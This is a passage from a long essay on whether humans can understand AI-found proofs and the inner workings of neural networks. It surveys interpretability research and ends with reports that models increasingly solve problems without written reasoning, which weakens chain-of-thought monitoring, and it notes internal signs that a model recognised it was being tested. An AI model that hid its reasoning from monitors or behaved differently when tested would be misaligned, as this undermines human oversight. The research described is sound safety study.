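3. The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

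Number theorists know how to do the second and third steps, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the ceiling.

They can also say where the idea for the ceiling came from. According to Maier's account of the note, it comes from Sergei Stepanov's method for a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov constructed polynomials with zeros of high *multiplicity*. For example, (*x* − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero when *x* is 1. A polynomial can have only so many zeros of this kind, which limits how many solutions the original equation can have. But whole numbers have no derivatives, so it wasn't clear what multiplicity could mean for them. Alpöge says that Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

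Two attempts to explain why the chain works both leave out parts of the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. But it proves none of the thirteen outright, so readers who want proofs have to go back to the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein to give a much shorter derivation, but it too leaves out the proof of the crucial arithmetic bound.

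So within two weeks people had a clear account of everything except the hardest part. That part is difficult partly because it draws on so many subjects. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Hardly anyone knows all of that, but different people know different parts of it.

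Dehaye is less optimistic about the next stage and thinks the effort is stuck until someone finds a bigger idea. In the two days after the rewrite, contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the readable edition stayed at about 480,000 lines, and the number of statements the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5 per cent. He may be right, but two days is a very short time in mathematics. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete 500-page proof that no general formula can solve equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824.

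The same kind of machine that produced the unreadable version also did much of the work of shortening and explaining it. This fits Deutsch's view well, because he thinks tools can make up for what people lack, and here the tools were starting to give people ideas they could use in their own thinking. Rees could reply that the shortest account anyone can follow still omits the part that matters most. The evidence covers only two weeks, which is too short a period to give either view much support.

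### A readable proof with problems

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a very different proof. Vakil explains in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Alessandro Masullo had written it without any help from AI, and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing it. The draft is 940 pages and, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026), took twelve years of work.

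Vakil wrote that Masullo's draft was "so far looking good". But about eight hours later, Torres reports, he added that several people had told him of problems they had found in the proof with the help of various AI models. A blog post of 23 November, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Conrad as saying that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision". Mathematicians had therefore not yet accepted the draft as a proof.

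A mathematician who wanted to be sure that the hypothesis was true should have relied on Alpöge's 17 million lines. Masullo's 940 pages offered an argument that a mathematician could follow, though not easily. A readable proof can still be wrong, and Masullo's may explain nothing if it contains a serious mistake. If an expert like Conrad needs months to work through a human proof, it's too early to say much about how long a machine's proof will stay obscure.

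### Does a proof have to be readable?

Mathematicians first had this argument over the *four-colour theorem*, which says that four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by showing that any counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample. A computer took over a thousand hours to check the arrangements.

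In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and see that it works. He thought Appel and Haken had brought something like an experiment into mathematics, because their readers had to trust a machine. Others answered that readers also trust long hand calculations, which are more likely to contain mistakes. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a version of the proof that a proof-checking program could verify completely, which dealt with most of the worry about errors.

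The computer proof didn't give anyone a better idea of why four colours are enough. Later mathematicians cut the number of arrangements to check to 633, but fifty years on nobody has a proof short enough to check by hand. Mathematicians understand the strategy very well, and can explain why it works if every case on the list checks out. But there may be no explanation of why every case checks out, beyond going through the list. This is better evidence for Rees than the Riemann proof, although an alien might not have a better explanation either.

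De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, revive and strengthen the demand for readability. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. On this definition, Alpöge hasn't released a proof. Mathematicians can use the word that way, but it doesn't follow that the triumph was empty. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer depend on a guess. De Toffoli and Duede are right that most mathematicians wanted more than this.

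The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has to decide what it wanted. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The institute's president said that its rules date from before AI and that it hadn't made up its mind, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

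Adding a readable paper to a computer-checked proof doesn't always help people understand the result. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the two proofs don't correspond. A reader might follow the written argument, hear that a computer has checked the proof, and wrongly conclude that they understand why the result is true. Alpöge's release didn't carry this risk, because it came without a readable paper.

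### A result that people could follow at once

People can follow some results that machines find. In July 2026 Alpöge used another Claude model to refute the *Jacobian conjecture*, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas, such as the map that sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the space near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same everywhere, and not zero, then another polynomial map can undo the first. Here, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²) does so.

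A single map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture, because no map can undo it. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how the model found a counterexample on the day of the football World Cup final. The counterexample is a three-dimensional map, and a student can check it with a few lines of algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

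Checking the example doesn't explain why such maps exist or how anyone would think of this one. Tao called his post a "digestion" of the counterexample, and understanding it took more than multiplying out the formulas. But the whole counterexample fits on a page, so people could start working on it immediately.

The counterexample and the Riemann proof both come from Claude models of the same year, but they differ in how much a person has to take in to understand them. A machine that can find short arguments may produce long ones because nobody asked for short ones, and Alpöge says he was deliberately letting his grow. People will probably get more readable proofs when they ask for them, though it is much less clear that every theorem has a readable proof.

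### Can a chess player learn from a perfect machine?

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37", a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players. Expert commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but later understood its purpose. Board games are useful for studying how people learn from machines, because machines have long played better than people and researchers can measure whether players improve.

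In the early 1980s the American programmer Ken Thompson calculated perfect play for the chess endgame in which a king and two bishops face a king and a knight. His program started from the positions in which the stronger side had already succeeded and worked backwards until it had found the best move in every position. Since 1851 chess books had said that the side with the knight could draw in a certain corner position. Thompson's results showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight.

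Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked John Roycroft, an authority on endgames, to try to learn how to win against perfect defence. Roycroft studied in stages, with more access to the table as he went on, and tried to win positions after each stage. After months of work, he still fell well short of mastery.

Roycroft was only one person, and the table gave him the best move without a reason for it. Like AlphaZero, the table is extremely compressible, but that doesn't help someone playing a game. A player needs ideas that each cover many positions, and nobody knows whether a manageable number of them would be enough for perfect play.

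In a 2025 PNAS paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero, which represents each position it evaluates as a long list of numbers. The team searched these numbers for patterns that distinguished positions where AlphaZero chose a plan from positions where it rejected that plan. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that passed two tests. A concept had to be new, meaning more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players. It also had to be teachable, so the team had an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero study positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

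Four grandmasters then took part in three rounds. They first tried to find the best moves in some positions on their own. Next they studied positions alongside the continuations AlphaZero chose. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first, by between about 6 and about 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging, but the study was tiny. Each player saw only a few dozen positions, so the smallest improvement amounts to about one extra correct answer. No comparison group studied ordinary positions for the same length of time, and the players may have improved partly because they learned to expect strange moves. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it, and players can learn to predict its choices without knowing the reasons for them.

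The study's most important limit for the dispute between Rees and Deutsch is that its teachability test discarded concepts a weaker network couldn't learn, so the team didn't test whether people could learn them. The study does show that people can learn some of the concepts a machine uses that are new to them. The grandmasters also had examples already sorted by idea, which Roycroft lacked. That may be why they did better, though the players and tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

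### Does explanation come later?

On one reading of these cases, explanation follows discovery after a delay. In their Nautilus essay, Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer point out that more people play chess than ever before, even though AlphaZero taught itself in nine hours to play better than any human, and that grandmasters use chess programs as coaches. They think scientists will have more to do after superintelligent AI arrives, because science aims at understanding as well as useful results.

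They also mention marathon runners, who carry on although cars are faster, and makers of mechanical watches, who survived the invention of quartz watches. These are good reasons to think that people will go on trying to understand things for their own sake, but not that they will succeed. A runner doesn't have to keep up with a car, but a scientist who wants to know what a machine has discovered has to follow the result.

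In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao says that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining and checking results. The most valuable part, he says, comes when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last.

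The record so far gives this reading some support. People could check the Jacobian counterexample in minutes, and they had the outline of the Riemann proof within days. But after fifty years, the four-colour theorem still has no proof that people can follow. An optimist can always ask for more time, so it's hard to see what would count against this reading. The same problem affects Deutsch's claim that culture is to blame when people fail to understand something.

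### Simple models and black boxes

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta draws a darker conclusion from her own experience as a neuroscientist. In *Apocalyptic Technology*, she recalls working with David Tolhurst in the early 2000s on cells in the primary visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. They hoped that the cells were *linear*, because scientists could then predict a cell's response to any picture by adding up its recorded responses to a few simple patterns. A short equation would describe the cell.

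The real cells' responses kept differing from the equation's predictions, because neighbouring cells influenced each other more than expected. Chirimuuta and Tolhurst added corrections and published three papers, but Tolhurst was never quite satisfied. About fifteen years later, Chirimuuta found that many laboratories had switched to deep neural networks, which predicted the cells' responses to realistic pictures far better but weren't based on any hypothesis about what the cells were doing. When she asked Tolhurst, he agreed that the new methods worked but said that "it means giving up on science".

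Chirimuuta thinks this shows that some things in nature, perhaps even a single brain cell, may be so complicated that only an equally complicated model can predict them, and then nobody can make sense of the model. She argues that scientists had always assumed otherwise, originally for religious reasons. Galileo and Newton expected nature to be simple because God had made it, and Galileo thought God had given people minds fit to understand its mathematics. If our minds came from evolution instead, she says, we have no reason to expect by default that they can understand nature.

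She may well be right about the history, but a belief can have a religious origin and still be true. Her argument about evolution is much like Pinker's and has the same weakness, since people already understand a great deal that their ancestors never needed to. The example of the visual cortex is more interesting because it concerns something people have tried hard to explain, but it only shows that one very simple hypothesis failed. The right explanation of the cell could be more complex than an equation with a few variables and still simpler than a network with millions of adjustable numbers.

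Some scientists have reacted by lowering their standards for understanding. Chirimuuta describes a 2019 experiment in James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT, in which researchers built a network that imitated cells in V4, a later visual area. They used the network to design pictures that would excite the cells more strongly than any others. Two neuroscientists commented that the experiment suggests a different idea of understanding, in which we understand a system if we can control it, as drivers understand their cars.

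This is closer to understanding than mere prediction is, because researchers can use the network to find out how a cell would respond to pictures the cell has never been shown. But they have to run the network again for every new picture. They still don't know how it works, and they need help to explain it when it behaves unexpectedly.

Chirimuuta claims only that some questions about nature may not have answers people can understand, so her conclusion is as modest as Rees's. A successful black box also doesn't show that nobody can explain the cell it imitates. As with the language models Sripada discusses, researchers can examine the network much more easily than the cell. If they could explain how the network makes its predictions, they would have a hypothesis about the cell to test in the brain.

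## How much of the inner workings of present AI systems can people explain?

Researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network and change any part of it to see what happens. But the companies that make large AI models can explain only a small part of what goes on inside them.

### Numbers without a procedure

A trained model is hard to explain because nobody wrote the procedure it follows. The parameters of a language model start out as random numbers. A training program feeds the model some text with the next word hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. For each parameter, the program calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the right word more probable, and adjusts it in that direction. After enough repetitions, the model can write an essay.

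Engineers wrote the training program and laid out the connections between the parameters, but they did not decide how the finished model would get from a question to an answer. By contrast, Deep Blue's programmers knew what each line of its code was for, because they had written it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to biology. The basic principles of evolution are simple, but the organisms it produces are intricate, and nobody could work out what the liver does from the theory of natural selection alone.

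*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover the missing procedure from the numbers. It has succeeded almost completely in a few very small networks.

### A network that adds by turning dials

One of these networks only adds two numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37, which is 150 minus 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small version of the kind of network inside language models on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorised these sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it quite suddenly began to get nearly all the others right, so it must have found a general method that nobody had given it.

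Neel Nanda worked out the method from the network's parameters, of which there are over 200,000:

1. Each number becomes a position on each of five dials. On one dial, adding 1 to the number moves the hand by 14/113 of a full turn. On the others it moves by 35, 41, 42 and 52 hundred-and-thirteenths. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the hand's angle.
2. To add the two numbers, the network adds their angles on each dial. It does this with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*, which use only the coordinates it already has.
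3. It compares the resulting position with the position of every possible answer from 0 to 112. The score of an answer is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite.
4. It adds up the scores from all five dials, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The network needs several dials because on any one of them some wrong answers come very close to the right one. For 100 + 50, the first dial can barely tell 45 from 37, but the others separate them easily. If all five dials counted equally, the scores would be:

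| Movement per step, in 113ths of a turn | Score of 37 (right) | Score of 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The numbers inside the network rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs increase, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The stage that turns the neurons' activity into scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each dial. A simple formula for a single dial also roughly predicts the behavior of 433 of the 512 neurons.

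In the most convincing tests, the team changed the network. When they replaced those 433 neurons with the formulas, a standard measure of error rose by only 3 per cent and the network gave no more wrong answers than before. Removing any one of the five dials from the output seriously harmed the network's performance. When the team removed everything except the dials, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been adding to the error.

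This is a full explanation. Anyone who knows it can say how the network will handle a sum it has never processed, and what would go wrong without one of the dials. It also helped with a problem it wasn't designed for, which was why the network had seemed to discover its method all at once. By watching the dials during training, the team found that the dials formed between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass. Most of this happened before the network got any better at new sums. It improved on those when it shed what it had memorised.

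Multiplication modulo a prime number looked much harder to explain. Networks learned it, but when researchers analysed them in the way that had worked for addition, they found a mess of waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this analysis used the wrong mathematics. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and clock arithmetic has its own version of them. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 is 5 more than 7. When the numbers were arranged by their logarithms, the mess became a few clean waves, which showed that this network, too, was adding on dials.

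So the multiplication network had seemed opaque because people were describing it in unsuitable terms. Other networks that look like noise may also be understandable. But people found the right terms only because mathematicians had worked out this kind of logarithm long before, and nobody has a comparable theory of how to answer questions about cooking or write a sonnet.

### From Dallas to Austin

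A language model with 100 billion parameters is over 400,000 times as big as the addition network, and it does many tasks instead of one. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that researchers would need to automate it for larger models. Nobody has explained an entire large model, but people can now partly explain how such a model arrives at a particular answer.

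In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with a method called *circuit tracing*. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at any time, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a sentiment. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others, delete the unimportant ones, and group those with similar meanings.

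In their simplest example, the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", so the model was not just recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside these steps.

The graph describes the imitation, so the team checked it by interfering with the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The model would not have responded in these ways if it had only memorised a sentence.

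Less expectedly, the team found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" were active before the second line began. The model then wrote a line that led up to that word. The team found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs describe an imperfect imitation of the model and include gaps that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain how the model moves information from one word to another, which is a large part of what needs explaining. But a failure may be due to the imitation rather than the model, so the other three quarters of the prompts aren't evidence that anything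 in the model is beyond human understanding.

By May 2026, researchers at Anthropic could get descriptions of a model's internal activity in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a model. One copy turned the numbers inside the model at a given moment into text, and the other reconstructed the numbers from that text alone. The team trained both copies to make the reconstructed numbers as close as possible to the originals, so the text had to carry information about them. When the team examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions mentioned that the situation was probably a test, although the model had not written anything like this.

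This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code that only looks like English, so the team confirmed its main findings by other methods. The method is also somewhat circular, since people are relying on one model they can't explain to translate another.

### Does each neuron have a job?

Circuit tracing uses an imitation of the model because researchers had given up on interpreting neurons directly. In 2023 Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14 on how well people could interpret them, and the median score was 0. A well-known neuron in an older image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons will pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

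Nick Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. He helped discover the original evidence for superposition and works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He counted the positive and negative activity of each neuron separately in Qwen3-32B, a language model developed in China. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the resulting units have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In his view, most neurons that appear to have several jobs developed them from a single original job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

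Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what you count as one job. The Information calls the work controversial in the headline of *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on which Cammarata also worked, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), who are at Anthropic, provide more independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, which makes sense because the neuron makes the word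 "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

If this holds up, people made the same mistake about neurons as about the multiplication network. It would be a considerable success for optimists like Deutsch, because a few years ago most neurons seemed impossible to explain. But a list of what every neuron does would not yet explain the model, just as a list of every employee's job doesn't explain why a company went bankrupt. Reading such a list for Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons, would also take nearly 14 years of working days at one minute per description.

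Anthropic's interpretability team, a leading one, no longer makes fully understanding models its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team used to pursue this goal by taking models apart into interpretable components. Over the past year, he wrote, it had moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of abstraction. His main reason is urgency, because models have misbehaved and people need to know why. He doesn't say that full understanding is impossible.

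### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Even an explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network so small that they could list the possible explanations of it. The network computes XOR, meaning it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1.

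The network had two inner layers of three neurons each. The team found 85 parts of it that could each compute XOR perfectly alone. The neurons in each part could be interpreted as steps of logic in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total, most of which contradict each other. The team also started from two recipes for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each recipe.

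One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If you count any activity above 0 as "yes", then "yes" means that at least one input is 1. If you count only activity above 1 as "yes", it means that both are.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the team widened the inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this first type rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each task. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should say why. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they still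 found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

By Deutsch's standard, these are bad explanations, because people can vary them freely and they still pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which would require an explanation to account for everything in the network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because it would be odd to reject an account just for having one more neuron than a completely different one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging explanations of networks by the virtues scientists look for in theories, such as explaining many observations with a few regularities. The account of the addition network does well by that measure, since the same five dials appear at every stage.

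A richer vocabulary would also help. The neuron whose activity was 0, 1 or 2 is ambiguous only if we insist on reading its activity as yes or no. If we describe it as adding its inputs, the ambiguity disappears. Some of the 45,543 explanations may conflict only because they describe arithmetic in terms of logic.

Researchers should still be careful about claiming to have found "the" explanation of what a model does, and even more careful about claiming it for a whole type of network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could lead networks to add in quite different ways, although the paper argues that these networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. But having too many explanations is almost the opposite of the situation Rees has in mind, because people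 can understand all 45,543 explanations and just can't tell which to believe.

### Do models share our concepts?

The explanation of the Dallas answer works only because the model has something close to our concept of Texas. The match needn't be exact, and Lindsey and colleagues say their labels for features are very rough. However, when they replaced the Texas features with features for places that aren't American states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer, which suggests that the model groups states together much as we do. Anthropic also reports that Claude sometimes uses the same internal concepts for the same sentence in different languages.

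In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT made a more general argument that models should come to share concepts. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* is named after Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so Huh and colleagues argue that different models should come to represent that world in the same way as they get better at predicting their own kind of data.

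To test this, Huh and colleagues gave about a thousand pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, they found the ten others that the model treated as most similar. If the models agree, the pictures most similar to a photograph of a harbour should be the ones whose captions are most similar to its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision model, even though they had learned from text alone. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16, on a scale where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 means strong agreement.

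In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues objected that some measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of concepts disappeared, but the networks still matched on which concepts were close neighbours. A test with a thousand pictures is also coarse, because two models that both place a spaniel nearest the only other dog in the collection might differ on which dog is nearest if there were a hundred.

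Even perfect convergence between models wouldn't show that their concepts match ours. Nearly all these models learned from human writing and photographs, so they may agree with each other because they copied us. A mind that learned from something else might not share our concepts. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and grandmasters had to study some of its concepts. If there is one best way to represent the world, the most capable models might also converge on it while humans do not, as Rees would predict.

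### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They treat interpretability as a problem of communication and propose that people and models share new words, rather than concluding that people can't understand machines. A good new word would be abstract enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

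They tried this with two words. One lets a user control the length of a model's answers, and the other makes the answers more varied. The method works, but people already had the concepts of length and variety, so these words help a machine to understand people. It is harder to teach people a word for a concept that only the machine has.

If researchers found a feature that made no sense to them and called it "blork", they could talk about it and even switch it on and off without understanding it, like the man in the Chinese room, who manipulates symbols he cannot read. To learn what "blork" means, they would need examples, contrasts and practice, like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves. People do learn concepts this way. A medical student who at first sees only grey smudges on an X-ray learns to recognise pneumonia after studying a few hundred.

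Some machine concepts might have no human translation. Suppose a feature is active exactly when some combination of 10,000 conditions is met, and the combination can't be divided into smaller meaningful groups. A person could check whether the feature applied to a new case, but could never see why those cases belong together. Nobody has shown that any model contains such a concept, but it can't be ruled out, because researchers naturally describe what they recognise and mostly publish the examples that made sense.

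English descriptions like those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues might help people look for concepts that English can't express. If the second copy of the model can't fully recover the numbers from the text, some information was lost. English may be unable to express it, or the first copy may have described it badly. If more training or a few new words improved the description, the second explanation would be more likely.

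### Reasoning that leaves no written steps

Until recently, people could follow much of what a model was doing without looking inside it, because many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This written reasoning may leave out what really led to the answer, but it is often informative.

Models now depend less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, measured how hard a mathematical problem a model could solve without writing any working (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. None of the earlier models the institute tested had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. Lindsey says that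 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is likewise much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. In the technical report behind the institute's announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the changes they track are happening faster than they anticipated.

This seems to be a side effect of making models better. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report that models that predict text better before any further training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. The researchers therefore expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models become more capable.

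Researchers will have to find the missing steps inside the network. The best-known example of circuit tracing has only two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while a solution that takes a good student forty minutes has many more. People could ask the model to write out a solution afterwards and could probably follow it, since it is only competition mathematics. They would then understand the answer without knowing how the model found it.

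### Which of these obstacles could be permanent?

The size of the models and the decline of written reasoning are practical obstacles. They leave more for people to find out, but nothing that better tools could not reveal. Complexity theorists have shown that the smallest circuit behind a behaviour may take impossibly long to find, but other intelligent beings with computers would have the same difficulty.

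It may be impossible in principle to narrow the explanations of a network down to one. If two explanations agreed on the result of every possible experiment, no amount of research would decide between them. The explanations of the XOR network don't all agree to that extent, since they have passed only certain kinds of test, and stricter tests would eliminate many of them. If several survived every possible test, a superhuman researcher would be no more able than a human to choose between them. Physicists have a similar choice when they describe a planet's motion in terms of forces or of energy, and they don't regard planets as incomprehensible because of it.

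The remaining obstacles are concepts with no human translation and explanations with no parts small enough for a person to grasp. Of the obstacles discussed here, only these could affect people and not some other kind of mind. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a conjecture they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which is roughly that people can understand what networks have learned. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this principle is true. The principle is a narrower version of Deutsch's claim and, like that claim, is unproved. Even the no-coincidence conjecture would not establish the principle, because that conjecture concerns reasons a computer can check.

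The evidence so far mildly favors the optimists, because several things that looked like noise turned out to have simple descriptions. But present models are a fairly easy test, since they learned most of their concepts from us. Deutsch doesn't think language models are people in his sense, so a complete explanation of one would not show that humans could understand a superhuman mind. The neurons that Cammarata can't yet interpret are only weak support for Rees, unless someone could show that they will still make no sense after people have better tools and more concepts.
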